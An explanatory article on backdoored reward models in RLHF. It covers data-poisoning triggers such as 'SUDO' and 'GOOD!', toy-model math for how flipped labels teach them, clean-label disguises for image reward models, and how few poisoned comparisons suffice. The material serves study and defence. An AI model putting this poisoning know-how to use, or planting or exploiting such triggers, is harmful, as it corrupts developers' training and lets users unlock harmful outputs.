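# Backdoored reward models: hidden triggers that earn high scores

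## What is a backdoored reward model, and who could plant one?

A reward model is a neural network that reads a prompt and a response and returns a single number rating how good the response is. Developers use these scores to train language models. The language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A backdoored reward model scores ordinary text sensibly, but when a certain word, phrase, style or other pattern appears, it gives the scores an attacker intended. Security researchers call that pattern the trigger. The usual way to plant a backdoor is data poisoning, which means adding doctored examples to the reward model's training data. The poisoning rate is the share of examples that the attacker controls.

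### From human preferences to a trained model

Reward models are part of reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the technique that became widely known with ChatGPT. Lambert's textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2025) describes RLHF as one component of a longer process called post-training, alongside newer methods that reward a model for solving problems whose answers a program can check. RLHF is still the main post-training method for style and for preferences that are hard to quantify.

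The work has four stages. In the first, supervised fine-tuning, developers take a network that can only continue a text and train it on sample conversations until it answers questions. Next, they collect comparisons. The fine-tuned model writes two responses to the same prompt, and a human annotator marks the better one. Lambert illustrates differences of style with a user who is panicking about a presentation the next day. One reply bluntly tells the user to practise the slides, get some sleep and stop overthinking. The other, warmer reply acknowledges how stressful this must be, then suggests one quick run-through and some rest. Suppose the annotator marks the warmer reply as better. The prompt, the two replies and that label make one comparison, and public datasets hold tens or hundreds of thousands of them.

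In the third stage developers train the reward model on these comparisons. They usually start from the fine-tuned language model itself and add a small layer that turns the network's internal state at the end of the text into one number. The standard training loss takes its name from the Bradley-Terry model, a statistical model of paired comparisons. Write x for the prompt, y₊ for the preferred response, y₋ for the rejected one and r for the reward model's score. The loss on one comparison is then

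L = −log σ( r(x, y₊) − r(x, y₋) ), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z)).

The function σ maps any number to a value between 0 and 1, which serves as the predicted probability that a person would prefer y₊. Training lowers the loss by raising that probability for the choices people made. If the warm reply scores 2.0 and the blunt one 0.5, the difference is 1.5, the probability is about 0.82 and the loss is about 0.20. If the scores were swapped, the loss would rise to about 1.70. Adding 10 to both scores would not change the Bradley-Terry loss, which depends only on the difference between them.

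The last stage trains the language model, now called the policy, against the reward model. The policy writes responses to many prompts, the reward model scores them, and an optimization algorithm, often proximal policy optimization (PPO), adjusts the policy to earn higher scores. Developers normally subtract a penalty that grows as the policy drifts from its starting point, so training maximizes the average score minus β times a measure of drift, where β sets the strength of the penalty. A simpler alternative is to sample many responses per prompt, keep the one with the top score and fine-tune on it. In both methods, the annotators are no longer involved, and their preferences reach the policy only through the reward model, along with anything else someone has put into it.

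### Two conditions and two forms

A backdoored reward model must score responses about as accurately as one trained on clean data when the trigger is absent, or its owner will notice and discard it. Researchers check this with clean accuracy, which is how often the model correctly ranks the two responses in a test comparison that doesn't contain the trigger. The model must also give the scores the attacker wants when the trigger is present. Researchers measure how often this happens with the attack success rate.

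An attacker may want one of two things, which the literature does not always distinguish. The first is a bonus for any response that contains the trigger. Shen, Chen and colleagues (2023) built a backdoor of this kind in an appendix to *The Trickle-down Impact of Reward (In-)consistency on RLHF*, which is mostly about other weaknesses of reward models. They altered 1% of the training examples by putting either the word "GOOD!" or a fixed complimentary sentence in front of a response and relabeling that response as the preferred one. They then added the trigger to test responses that were not labeled as preferred and counted how often the reward model picked them. With "GOOD!" as the trigger, a 7-billion-parameter reward model picked them 85.5% of the time, averaged over four datasets, while its clean accuracy fell only from 75.3% to 74.6%. In the presentation example, the blunt reply with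 "GOOD!" in front of it would beat the warm one.

The other form is a reversal of preferences when the prompt contains the trigger. Rando and Tramèr (2023), in *Universal Jailbreak Backdoors from Poisoned Human Feedback*, worked with comparisons in which annotators had marked the more harmless of two responses. They added the word "SUDO" to the end of some prompts and swapped the labels. The aim was a reward model for which

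r(p, rejected) < r(p, chosen), but r(p + trigger, rejected) > r(p + trigger, chosen).

The responses are the same in both lines, and only the prompt p has changed. Because the trigger is in the prompt that both responses share, it cannot single out one of them. It has to change the standard the reward model uses to rank them. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* (2026) tests for this by inserting the suspected trigger at the end of the shared prompt, scoring the same two responses again, and checking whether their order flips.

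The best-known experiments, by Rando and Tramèr, study the reversal. A result about one form may not hold for the other, so it helps to distinguish a response-side trigger, which can appear in only one of the two responses, from a prompt-side trigger, which both responses share. Neither has to be an odd word. *GREAT* (2025) recounts that backdoor triggers in older language-processing systems ranged from rare tokens to natural phrases and patterns of syntax or style.

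Percentages from different studies can measure different things. Rando and Tramèr report accuracy when the trigger is present, so a low figure means a successful attack. At a poisoning rate of 5%, their 7-billion-parameter reward model ranked 74.4% of ordinary test comparisons correctly and 28.2% of triggered ones. Random guessing would score about 50%, so the trigger mostly reversed the model's judgment rather than just making it random. As a control, they tested an unpoisoned model, which scored 73.1% without "SUDO" and 73.3% with it, so the word does nothing on its own. Shen and colleagues give no such control for their success rates, and since their unpoisoned model already misjudged about a quarter of comparisons, some of the 85.5% would probably have occurred anyway. *RLHFPoison* (2023), in which the trigger is the everyday word "How" and the attacker wants longer answers, reports how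 often a trained policy's answers are longer than a baseline model's. This happened 70% of the time with the trigger and 54% without it.

### Noise, reward hacking and bias

Preference data contains many accidental labeling errors because annotators disagree and get tired. The Bradley-Terry model allows for this by treating the labeler as a noisy source whose answers are only probably right, as *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (2023) points out. Suppose people prefer the warm reply 80% of the time, and a random 10% of labels are then flipped by mistake. The warm reply will still win in 74% of the recorded comparisons (0.9 × 0.8 + 0.1 × 0.2). Random errors like these shrink the margin but don't change which reply is preferred overall. If an attacker instead flips the same number of labels only where "SUDO" appears, the errors all point in a consistent direction, and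 a network can learn them as a rule.

Reward hacking occurs when a policy earns high scores by exploiting a flaw in its reward. For instance, reward models sometimes favor long answers, and a policy trained against such a model may pad its answers without improving them. That flaw is an accident of training. *Best-of-Venom* (Baumgärtner, Gao and colleagues, 2024) describes its own attack as the same kind of shortcut, but added on purpose by an adversary. A backdoor is also present before any policy exists to exploit it. Some accidental flaws closely resemble triggers. For example, automated judges wrongly accept "master keys", which are near-empty responses such as a lone colon, although nobody trained them to.

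The line between a backdoor and a general bias is harder to draw. The attack in *Best-of-Venom* makes a reward model favor responses that mention a chosen name, such as Coca Cola, in a flattering or unflattering way. Entezami and Naseh (2025), in *LLM Misalignment via Adversarial RLHF Platforms*, flip labels on comparisons that involve hate speech. Both attacks target only certain texts, but neither has a secret trigger. Anyone who tests the model on soft drinks or hate speech may find the problem, and users will run into it by accident. Entezami and Naseh's bias even showed up in overall accuracy, which fell from 65.7% to 59.1% for one small reward model when they flipped every targeted label. Rando and Tramèr's backdoored models lost almost no accuracy on text without the trigger. With a secret trigger, the attacker decides when the bad judgments appear, and a tester who does not know the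 trigger has little reason to try it. The difference is still one of degree, because a topic can serve as a trigger if it is obscure enough.

### Who has access

Attackers differ in what they can touch: the texts, the labels, the choice of which examples to corrupt, or the training run itself.

Rando and Tramèr assume that the attacker is an annotator who both writes prompts and ranks the two responses to each one. A dishonest annotator therefore controls the label and the prompt, including any trigger in it, and can choose which of their own prompts to poison. Because the language model writes the responses, this attacker can easily put a trigger in a prompt but would struggle to get one into a response. Rando and Tramèr acknowledge that the attack would be harder if different people wrote the prompts and ranked the responses. They simulated dishonest annotators by editing an existing dataset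 from the AI company Anthropic. Members of the public may have similar control wherever a company trains its models on users' feedback. Entezami and Naseh describe earlier work by Chen and colleagues in which the attackers are ordinary users who slip trigger words into their prompts.

The publisher of a preference dataset has more control over the data. Human labels are expensive, so many developers download comparisons that others have collected. Baumgärtner and colleagues assume an attacker who can insert whole comparisons into such a dataset. This attacker chooses the examples, texts and labels, but cannot control how anyone later uses the data. They had a language model write planted replies that closely resembled genuine ones. Even if a developer trains on the poisoned comparisons, the attack may still fail. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* (2026) reports a trial in which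 10% of the comparisons were poisoned and the attack succeeded 30% of the time on one language model and 7% on another. That trial used direct preference optimization, which trains the policy on comparisons without a separate reward model, so it is weak evidence of how easily the same data would backdoor a reward model.

Someone who publishes a reward model for others to download controls the texts, labels, selection and training behind it. *BadGPT* (Shi, Liu and colleagues, 2023), the first demonstration of a backdoor in this kind of training, assumed such an attacker, whose victim fine-tunes a language model with the supplied reward model. The victim can't check the data because they receive only the network's weights.

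The operator of a training platform, where customers bring their own comparisons, could also plant a backdoor. In Entezami and Naseh's scenario, the platform contains a hidden classifier that detects comparisons on the attacker's chosen topic and swaps their labels before training starts, leaving the customer's texts unchanged. A real operator could presumably alter the texts or the reward model as well. Tampered copies of open-source training software would give an attacker the same access; one popular library, TRL, had over 8 million downloads by Entezami and Naseh's count. Promptfoo's vendor catalogue entry *RLHF Preference Data Poisoning* lists the label-swapping attack as reported by its paper, with no independent reproduction on record.

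Researchers disagree about how realistic these attacks are. Shen and colleagues call the feasibility of their own attack questionable because most institutions select and guard their data carefully. Rando and Tramèr argue that preference data is hard to curate, and that poisoned prompts do not stand out in a dataset meant to teach harmlessness because it is already full of harmful prompts. Both views can be right for different developers. A laboratory that hires and monitors its own annotators has mainly those annotators to worry about, whereas a small team that downloads its preference data or its reward model depends much more on strangers.

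A limited search found no documented case of a backdoored reward model outside research, but this is weak reassurance because a successful backdoor leaves ordinary test results intact. The closest real events involve other kinds of data. ExecutiveGov's *Securing Defense AI Against Data Manipulation* mentions the Pravda network, a group of pro-Russian websites and social media accounts that tried to get chatbots to repeat its propaganda, but it used web text, not preference labels. Digital Trends' *This experiment shows how easy it is to poison an open-weight AI* covers a demonstration by the security researcher Katie Paxton-Fear, who needed ten poisoned examples, about an hour and less than $100 to make a downloadable language model write code with a serious security hole. She fine-tuned the language model directly, without a reward model.

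## How do poisoned comparisons teach the trigger, and does it matter whether it sits in the prompt or the response?

Training adjusts a reward model's scores until they predict the labels, so the model learns a trigger the same way it learns to prefer a warm reply to a blunt one. If a rare word appears only in comparisons that an attacker has labeled, the word is a good predictor of those labels. What the model learns depends on where the word is. If the word is in one of the two responses, the model can learn to add a bonus to that response's score. If it is in the prompt, both responses share it, so the model has to learn to judge the responses differently when the word appears.

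A toy model with three weights makes both cases easy to calculate. It is only an illustration with invented numbers, since real reward models have up to billions of weights. Suppose that the score of a response is

score = a × quality + b × (trigger in response) + c × (trigger in prompt) × quality.

Each bracket equals 1 if the trigger is there and 0 if it isn't. Quality is a number representing whatever honest annotators care about, and a is its weight. The weight b is a bonus for a response that contains the trigger, and c changes how much quality counts when the trigger is in the prompt. Training sets the weights to minimize the Bradley-Terry loss.

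In a comparison without the trigger, b and c are both multiplied by zero. Training on ordinary comparisons therefore doesn't change these two weights, and they don't affect how the model judges such comparisons. This is why a backdoored reward model can keep its clean accuracy.

### A trigger in the response

Suppose an attacker puts the trigger in the worse response of some comparisons, where the gap in quality is D, and labels them so that the triggered response wins a share f of the time. Its score minus the other response's score is b − aD, so the model predicts that it will win with probability σ(b − aD). The loss is lowest when this prediction equals f, which gives

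b = aD + ln( f / (1 − f) ).

The first term makes up for the lower quality of the triggered response, and the second makes it win as often as it does in the labels. If aD = 2 and f = 0.95, then b = 2 + 2.94, or about 4.9. Any response that contains the trigger gets this bonus, so it would tie with an untriggered response that was 4.9 points better. That gap is much wider than any in the poisoned comparisons.

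If the triggered response always wins, f is 1 and no finite bonus minimizes the loss. Every increase in b lowers the loss, but by less and less. When b reaches 4.9, the upward push from a poisoned comparison is 5% of its maximum, and at 7 it is 0.7%. The bonus keeps growing slowly until training stops.

Besides the word "GOOD!", Shen and colleagues tried the sentence "THAT IS A GOOD QUESTION!" as a response-side trigger, at the same 1% poisoning rate. They trained two sizes of reward model, one based on GPT-2 and the other on LLaMA. Each model learned from one of four datasets, covering question answering, translation, summaries and paraphrases of tweets. The table gives averages over the four, calculated from the results for each dataset because two of the averages printed in the paper don't match those results.

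| Trigger | Reward model | Attack success rate | Clean accuracy | Clean accuracy of an unpoisoned model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Word | GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | 86.2% | 68.6% | 70.2% |
| Word | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 85.5% | 74.6% | 75.3% |
| Sentence | GPT-2, 0.1 billion weights | 89.2% | 68.1% | 70.2% |
| Sentence | LLaMA, 7 billion weights | 88.4% | 75.2% | 75.3% |

The sentence worked slightly better than the word, and the larger model was hardly any safer than the smaller one. In the toy model's terms, the bonus outweighed the difference in quality in 85% to 89% of the test comparisons, including some that the model would have misjudged anyway. The clean accuracy in the last row is probably too high. It depends on the tweet dataset, where accuracy supposedly rose from 83.5% to 88.7% after poisoning, while it fell by about two points on the other three datasets.

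Both triggers are also words of praise, which a reward model might favor without any poisoning. In an example from *Preference Instability in Reward Models*, which involves no planted trigger, a reward model correctly ranks two answers about the date of the Declaration of Independence. It reverses the ranking when the better answer ends with a warning that it may be harmful and the worse one ends with an assurance that it is helpful and safe. Shen and colleagues' results suggest that response-side poisoning works, but a meaningless trigger would have made it clearer how much of the effect came from the poison.

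### Why a common word makes a weak trigger

The formula for b assumes that the trigger appears only in poisoned comparisons. Suppose instead that the attacker chooses a common word such as "however". It already appears in one of the two responses in 1,000 honest comparisons, where the responses are equally good and the one with "however" wins half the time. The attacker adds 200 comparisons in which it always wins, again against equally good responses, so D = 0. The word now wins 700 comparisons and loses 500, and the bonus is

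b = ln(700 / 500) = 0.34.

With this bonus, a response containing "however" would beat an equally good response without it only 58% of the time. If the word had appeared naturally in 10 comparisons, the same 200 poisoned ones would have brought its record to 205 wins and 5 losses. The bonus would then be 3.7, and the response with the trigger would win 98% of the time.

When responses are equally good, the trigger's bonus is b = ln(1 + 2P/N), where P is the number of poisoned wins and N is the number of natural occurrences. The rest of the dataset doesn't affect the bonus. If "however" occurs naturally 1,000 times, an attacker would need 9,000 poisoned comparisons to give it a bonus of 2.94, enough to win 95% of the time. This is why attackers favor strings like "SUDO", which almost nobody else uses.

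The attacker also gains more from each comparison if the triggered response is clearly worse than its rival. With aD = 2 instead of 0, the 200 poisoned comparisons would raise the bonus for "however" from 0.34 to about 0.66, because only a larger bonus can explain why such poor responses win. But a human reviewer is also most likely to question these comparisons.

### A trigger in the prompt

Now suppose the trigger is in the prompt, and the score has an extra term d, which is a plain bonus for any response to a triggered prompt. For two responses with qualities q₁ and q₂, the difference in score is

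(a × q₁ + d) − (a × q₂ + d) = a × (q₁ − q₂).

The Bradley-Terry loss depends only on the difference between the two responses' scores, so the bonus d cancels, and no number of poisoned comparisons could teach the model a value for it. The bonus would be of little use to the attacker anyway, because it would raise the score of every response to the prompt by the same amount.

A prompt-side trigger can therefore work only by changing the value of something that differs between the responses. In the toy model this is quality, and the weight c does the work. When the trigger is in the prompt, the difference in score is (a + c) × (q₁ − q₂). If the response that is worse by D wins a share f of the poisoned comparisons, the best fit is

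c = −a − ln( f / (1 − f) ) / D.

With a = 1, D = 2 and f = 0.95, c is about −2.5. The weight on quality is normally +1, but it falls to about −1.5 when the trigger is in the prompt. A response that is two points better would win 88% of the time without the trigger and 5% with it.

The model's preference reverses only when c falls below −1. At −0.5 the model still scores the better response higher, but by a smaller margin, and at −1 it scores the two equally. A half-learned prompt-side trigger might therefore only shrink the margin, while a half-learned response-side trigger is already useful to an attacker, since even a small bonus can decide between two similar responses.

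*Preference Instability in Reward Models* gives an example of the full reversal. When the question is which U.S. state produces the most peaches, a backdoored reward model correctly ranks an answer naming California above one naming Georgia. When "SUDO" follows the question, the model ranks the Georgia answer higher, although neither answer has changed.

Rando and Tramèr have more systematic evidence. For each test comparison, they plotted the difference between the two responses' scores without the trigger against the difference with it. In unpoisoned models the two differences were strongly and positively correlated, as expected if "SUDO" made no difference. As the poisoning rate rose, the correlation became negative and then grew stronger. With the trigger, the harmful response began to score higher even in comparisons where the harmless one had the largest lead without it. A negative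 weight on quality, like a + c in the toy model, produces this pattern, whereas scrambled scores would have produced no correlation. The plots can't show how large that weight is because Rando and Tramèr rescaled both axes.

A reversal is plausibly harder for a network to learn than a bonus, because the network has to combine the trigger with a judgment about the responses. These experiments can't show whether that is true, because Shen and colleagues tested only response-side triggers, Rando and Tramèr tested only prompt-side ones, and the two studies used different data and measures. Another experiment compared triggers in the response, the instruction and the grading rubric, but it tested judges that write out their verdicts.

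### What a single flipped label does

The formulas for b and c describe where training ends up. Training gets there in small steps, each of which calculates the gradient, the direction of change in the weights that would raise the loss fastest, and moves the weights the opposite way. Yang, Xu and Lai (2026), in *Efficient Preference Poisoning Attack on Offline RLHF*, worked out how flipping one label changes the gradient.

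Recall the user who is panicking about a presentation, and suppose the warm reply scores 1.5 points more than the blunt one. The correct label pushes this difference up, but only with a strength of 0.18, because the model already gives the warm reply an 82% chance of winning. A flipped label would push the difference down with a strength of 0.82. The flip therefore changes the push by 0.18 + 0.82 = 1. If the replies had equal scores, the two pushes would be 0.5 each, and they would again add up to 1. They always do. Flipping a label thus changes the gradient of the loss by

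(gradient of the preferred response's score) − (gradient of the rejected response's score).

In a linear reward model, the gradient of a score is the list of the response's features. The effect of a flip is then the difference between two such lists, which stays the same throughout training. In a neural network the formula still holds, but the gradients change as the weights do.

The toy model has three features: quality, trigger in response, and quality times trigger in prompt. In an example comparison, the preferred response is higher in quality by 2.

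- If there is no trigger, the difference between the lists is (2, 0, 0). A flipped label affects only a.
- If the trigger is in the rejected response, the difference is (2, −1, 0). A flipped label pushes a down and b up.
- If the trigger is in the prompt, the difference is (2, 0, 2). A flipped label pushes a and c down together.

Poisoned comparisons therefore lower *a*, the weight the model gives to quality in general. Thousands of ordinary comparisons push *a* back up, but none of them affects *b* or *c*. By the end of training, *a* is roughly where it would have been without the attack, but the poison's effect on *b* and *c* remains.

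A flipped label also can't teach the model a trigger that isn't in the text. This limits an attacker who can change labels but not prompts or responses. *Cost-Minimized Label-Flipping Poisoning Attack to LLM Alignment* (2025) calls such label-only access arguably the most realistic scenario. To plant a backdoor, the attacker would have to use a word or topic that already occurs in some of the comparisons. Any honest labels on comparisons with that word or topic would then work against the attack, just as the 1,000 natural uses of "however" did.

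Yang and colleagues mainly study direct preference optimization (DPO), which has no separate reward model. The cancellation applies there too, because a term that depends only on the prompt drops out of the DPO derivation when one response's reward is subtracted from the other's. Yang and colleagues assume a simple "log-linear" policy, for which each label flip again has a fixed effect. An attacker who wants a particular policy can then look for the smallest set of flips whose effects add up to the right total. Finding this set is computationally hard in general, and for some targets no such set exists.

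In one test on 50 real comparisons, both of Yang and colleagues' search methods found the seven label flips that led to a target policy. Retraining on the flipped labels moved the policy well away from the one that honest labels produced. But the researchers had constructed the target from seven known flips, which guaranteed that a solution existed. The test also didn't involve a trigger. It shows that an attacker can find the right labels to flip, but not that seven flips would be enough for a target of the attacker's choice.

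For log-linear DPO, getting close to the right gradient provably also gets close to the target policy. The result for reward models comes with no such guarantee, because a policy still has to be trained on the poisoned reward model, and the outcome depends on the optimization algorithm, the penalty for drifting from the starting point, and the kind of policy.

Preferences and behavior can differ even in DPO, which has no second stage. *Adversarial Benchmarks and BenchDoor Attacks* tested this method with poisoned comparisons that favored responses that were negative about AI. After training, both language models gave the negative response a higher probability than the alternative in nearly all of these comparisons, but this preference carried over only partly to the answers they wrote for new prompts.

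### What the toy model leaves out

The toy model is given a number for quality and a feature that is 1 only when the trigger is present. A neural network has to learn what quality is from the same comparisons, including the poisoned ones, and learn to detect the trigger from whatever distinguishes the poisoned texts. That might be the exact word or something broader, such as any odd string in capitals at the end of a prompt.

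Some evidence suggests that networks develop a recognizable internal signal. *Preference Instability in Reward Models* analyzed reward models with a sparse autoencoder, a tool that breaks a network's internal activity into many features, few of which are active at once. Inputs that had reversed the model's ranking, whether through a backdoor or otherwise, activated a distinct set of these features. The difference was nearly invisible in the raw activity. This is consistent with a trigger term, but it doesn't show that the term multiplies quality as c does.

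A real reversal may also be narrower than the one in the toy model, where c reverses every aspect of quality. Rando and Tramèr's poisoned comparisons were all about harmlessness, so their reward models could have learned to favor harmful responses after "SUDO" while still preferring clear answers to confused ones. The cancellation is also less exact in a network. The loss never directly rewards a bonus that both responses share, but each weight affects many inputs, so training may still raise or lower the scores of all responses to triggered prompts.

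Mathematical results are of limited help with these complications. *Policy Teaching via Data Poisoning in Learning from Human Preferences* (2025) analyzes attacks that add comparisons to produce a particular policy, but it relies on linear or log-linear assumptions and leaves open whether the attacks are feasible without those assumptions. The best evidence that the toy model is roughly right for backdoors in reward models comes from the experiments on real networks.

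### Poisoning with correct labels

The attacks described so far use wrong labels, which a reviewer might notice by reading the comparisons. A clean-label attack uses labels that look correct. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (2025) treats how clean a label is as a matter of degree, based on whether a person would assign the same label to the example.

In the toy model, correct labels teach very little about a response-side trigger. Suppose the attacker puts the trigger in the better of two responses, with aD = 2. Honest annotators would choose that response 88% of the time, but quality alone predicts this rate, so b stays at zero. Even a 95% win rate would raise the bonus b to only 0.94. The attacker needs comparisons where people prefer one response for a reason the reward model can't easily detect, so that training attributes the preference to the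 trigger instead.

Duan, Yao and colleagues (2025), in *BADREWARD*, created comparisons like this for text-to-image models. They wanted a word in the prompt to make the model add something nobody had asked for, such as eyeglasses when the prompt contained "old". A poisoned comparison had a prompt about an old person's face, one picture with glasses and one without. They generated the picture without glasses using fewer refinement steps and looser guidance from the prompt, to make annotators more likely to reject it. When annotators honestly pick the better picture, the reward model can learn to score pictures with glasses higher if the prompt contains "old".

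Although this trigger is in the prompt, its effect doesn't cancel, because the model learns a weight on the combination of the word in the prompt and glasses in the picture, and only one of the two pictures has glasses. A prompt-side trigger can therefore favor a particular kind of response as well as reverse a general standard.

A reviewer might still notice that the person with glasses keeps winning. Duan and colleagues therefore developed a disguise. Their reward model doesn't use the pixels of a picture directly. It uses a network called CLIP, which converts the picture into a list of 768 numbers. The attacker starts with an ordinary base picture and adjusts its pixels to find a picture x that minimizes

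‖CLIP(x) − CLIP(target)‖² + β ‖x − base‖²,

where the target is a picture with glasses. The first term brings the CLIP numbers close to those of the target. The second limits the visible changes, and β sets the balance between them. People see a face without glasses, while the reward model receives numbers that resemble those of a face with glasses.

Duan and colleagues poisoned 3% of a dataset based on 13,000 human-labeled pairs of pictures, then trained two image models against the resulting reward models. Before the attack, one of the image models, SD Turbo, drew glasses for 11% of the training prompts containing "old". After an attack using pictures with visible glasses, it drew them for 92% to 100% of those prompts, depending on which system had generated the poisoned pictures. When the poisoned pictures were disguised, the rate was 73% to 83%.

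Other combinations were much less reliable. When the attack was meant to add blood to pictures of traffic accidents, its success rate on new prompts ranged from 6% to 75% for SD Turbo, compared with 2% before the attack. Replacing the trigger words with synonyms, such as "elderly" for "old", lowered the success rate by 7 to 22 percentage points but didn't eliminate the effect.

These percentages describe the pictures that the image models drew, so they depend on how the policy was trained as well as on the reward model. Duan and colleagues also measured the disguised attack's effect on the reward model, whose scores run from 0 to 1. On the poisoned comparisons, the reward model scored the attacker's picture 0.90 to 0.98 higher than the other one on average. This bonus was close to the maximum that the scale allows, whereas the bonus in the toy model could grow without limit.

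The attack has two weak points. First, the labels are correct only if annotators choose the attacker's picture, which the weaker settings make more likely but can't guarantee. Second, the disguise depends on how the reward model processes pictures. Duan and colleagues' reward model used a CLIP network that stayed fixed during training, and a different network might not confuse the two faces.

It is unclear how much of this would work for text, because an attacker can't change a word by a tiny amount, as they can a pixel. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* notes that it is hard to make small changes to language without altering its meaning, and that many clean-label attacks on text resort to methods such as swapping in synonyms. An attacker who supplied both responses could make the triggered one better and let honest annotators choose it. But if the reward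 model can recognize the better writing, training puts little pressure on it to learn the trigger.

### Who can use the backdoor

A prompt-side trigger gives control to whoever writes the prompt. If the backdoor passes to the policy, a user can type "SUDO" into a chat window and get harmful answers without access to the reward model. Rando and Tramèr assume that developers reuse the poisoned prompts when they train the policy. The policy then encounters the trigger during training and can earn high scores for harmful answers to those prompts. The poisoned comparisons determine what the trigger does, which could be to unlock harmful answers in general or to add glasses to a face.

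A response-side trigger gives a bonus to whoever writes the response. In RLHF this is the policy, which can benefit only if it happens to write the trigger during training, and it may never write a rare string. The bonus is more useful to an attacker when the reward model scores text from outside sources. For example, if a developer used a backdoored reward model to select training data, anyone who knew the trigger could get a poor text accepted by adding the trigger to it, without a policy having to learn anything.

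The two placements also call for different tests. To check a suspected response-side trigger, a tester can add it to a response and see whether the score rises. A prompt-side trigger changes the scores of both responses in a comparison, so a change in one score may mean little. The tester needs two responses whose correct order is known, to check whether adding the trigger to the prompt reverses that order.

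## How few poisoned comparisons are enough?

Rando and Tramèr made the most detailed measurements. In their experiments, 212 poisoned comparisons, or 0.5% of the training data, caused a reward model to score the harmful response higher in more than half of the test comparisons with "SUDO" in the prompt. If it takes five minutes to write a prompt and rank two replies, one dishonest annotator could produce 212 comparisons in about 18 hours. Rando and Tramèr didn't test a smaller number, so the minimum could be lower.

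### Measuring the effect of the dose

Rando and Tramèr used Anthropic's public set of harmlessness comparisons, for which annotators had tried to provoke a language model into harmful behavior. They picked some of these comparisons at random, added the trigger, and swapped the labels.

Rando and Tramèr built their reward models from the 7-billion and 13-billion-parameter versions of LLaMA-2, Meta's family of language models. They first fine-tuned each language model on the preferred replies, including those from the poisoned comparisons, so it had already been trained on harmful replies after "SUDO" before it learned to score replies. They say the attack also works if this earlier stage uses clean data, but the doses below come from models fine-tuned on the poisoned data.

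They then scored about 2,200 test comparisons with and without "SUDO" in the prompt. The table shows how often each reward model agreed with the human label. When the trigger is present, lower agreement is better for the attacker. The paper gives the number of poisoned comparisons only for 0.5% and 10%, so the other counts are calculated from those.

| Poisoning rate | Poisoned comparisons | 7B, no trigger | 7B, with trigger | 13B, no trigger | 13B, with trigger |
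|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0 | 73.1% | 73.3% | 76.6% | 76.3% |
| 0.5% | 212 | 74.5% | 42.5% | 75.0% | 45.1% |
| 1% | about 425 | 74.6% | 42.3% | 75.8% | 42.0% |
| 3% | about 1,280 | 74.1% | 38.2% | 76.4% | 29.5% |
| 4% | about 1,700 | 74.0% | 30.4% | 76.0% | 31.4% |
| 5% | about 2,130 | 74.4% | 28.2% | 77.0% | 28.7% |
| 10% | 4,253 | 74.1% | 27.2% | 75.2% | 28.4% |

The paper's text once gives the smallest share of poisoned comparisons as 0.05%. This must be an error, because 212 out of roughly 42,500 comparisons is 0.5%, and the paper's tables also give 0.5%.

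Accuracy on clean comparisons does not reveal the attack at any of these poisoning levels. The poisoned 7B models were about a point more accurate on these comparisons than the unpoisoned one.

The larger model was no safer than the smaller one. On inputs with the trigger, it did slightly better when 0.5% of the comparisons were poisoned and much worse when 3% were. Rando and Tramèr found no clear effect of size, but their two models differed in size by less than a factor of two, so an effect would have been hard to detect.

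The choice of trigger made little difference either. In repeat experiments on the 7B model, six other strings all followed a similar trend. They included a single dollar sign, five question marks, the nonsense word "chuela2502" and the descriptive "BeHarmfulNow".

### Why 42.5% is only a partial reversal

The 7B model trained on 212 poisoned comparisons agrees with the human label 74.5% of the time without the trigger "SUDO" and 42.5% of the time with it, which is worse than guessing. If the trigger reversed every ranking, agreement would fall to 25.5%. The actual drop is 32 points out of a possible 49, or about 65%.

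If the trigger is as likely to reverse a wrong ranking as a correct one, the accuracies imply that it reversed about 65% of the model's rankings at the lowest poisoning rate, about 95% at a rate of 5%, and 97% at 10%. Without that assumption, they show only that at least 32% of the rankings were reversed at the lowest rate.

This also explains why poisoning more than 5% of the comparisons seems to have so little additional effect. At 5%, the 7B model's accuracy with the trigger is already within three points of the lowest value a complete reversal would produce.

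The toy model in the previous section can't produce a partial reversal like this. Its weight on quality is the same for every prompt, so once the weight turns negative, every ranking flips. A real network can apparently learn to reverse its rankings for some prompts before others.

Chance in the choice of test comparisons can't explain the 42.5% result, which is more than seven percentage points below guessing. With 2,200 comparisons, the sampling error is only about one point. The tables give one result per setting, so it is less clear how much the figures would vary if someone trained the same model again. At 3%, the two model sizes differ by almost nine points, while at 4% and 5% they differ by one point or less. Small differences between neighboring rows may therefore be random variation.

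Accuracy also records only which response scored higher, not by how much. Rando and Tramèr's plots show that the score margins in favor of the wrong response also grew as the share of poisoned comparisons rose. A policy trains on the scores themselves, so if the harmful reply scores only slightly higher, training does little to push the policy toward it. A share that brings accuracy below 50% may therefore be too small to corrupt a policy. In the same paper, corrupting a policy took poisoning about 5% of the comparisons.

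### Does it matter which comparisons the attacker poisons?

An attacker might do better by choosing which comparisons to poison instead of picking them at random. Rando and Tramèr tried two ways of choosing, both on the 7B model. In one, they poisoned the comparisons where a clean reward model's scores showed the largest gap between the harmless and the harmful reply. In the other, they poisoned only conversations about one topic, such as murder. The table gives accuracy with the trigger.

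| Poisoning rate | Random | Largest gap first | Single topic |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5% | 42.5% | 49.1% | 54.4% |
| 1% | 42.3% | 43.7% | 36.3% |
| 3% | 38.2% | 29.0% | 30.2% |
| 4% | 30.4% | 29.1% | 28.2% |
| 5% | 28.2% | 28.1% | 29.2% |
| 10% | 27.2% | 26.9% | not reported |

They concluded that the three strategies perform about equally well, which is true from 4% upward, where all three are close to a complete reversal. At 0.5%, random selection did best, and the single-topic attack didn't push accuracy below 50%. At 3%, random selection did worst, but that may partly be bad luck, since it lowered the 13B model's accuracy to 29.5% at the same rate.

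The result for the largest gaps is surprising because, in the toy model, a poisoned comparison moves the weight c in proportion to the gap in quality, so these comparisons should teach the reversal fastest. One possible explanation is that a random selection covers a wider range of prompts and replies, which matters most when there are few examples. The failure of the single-topic attack at 0.5% fits this explanation, but one training run per setting isn't enough to confirm it.

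The single-topic results are also evidence that the reversal spreads beyond the poisoned topic. Rando and Tramèr tested all their reward models on the same general set of comparisons. The reward model trained with about 1,280 poisoned comparisons on one topic reversed its judgment on harmful prompts in general.

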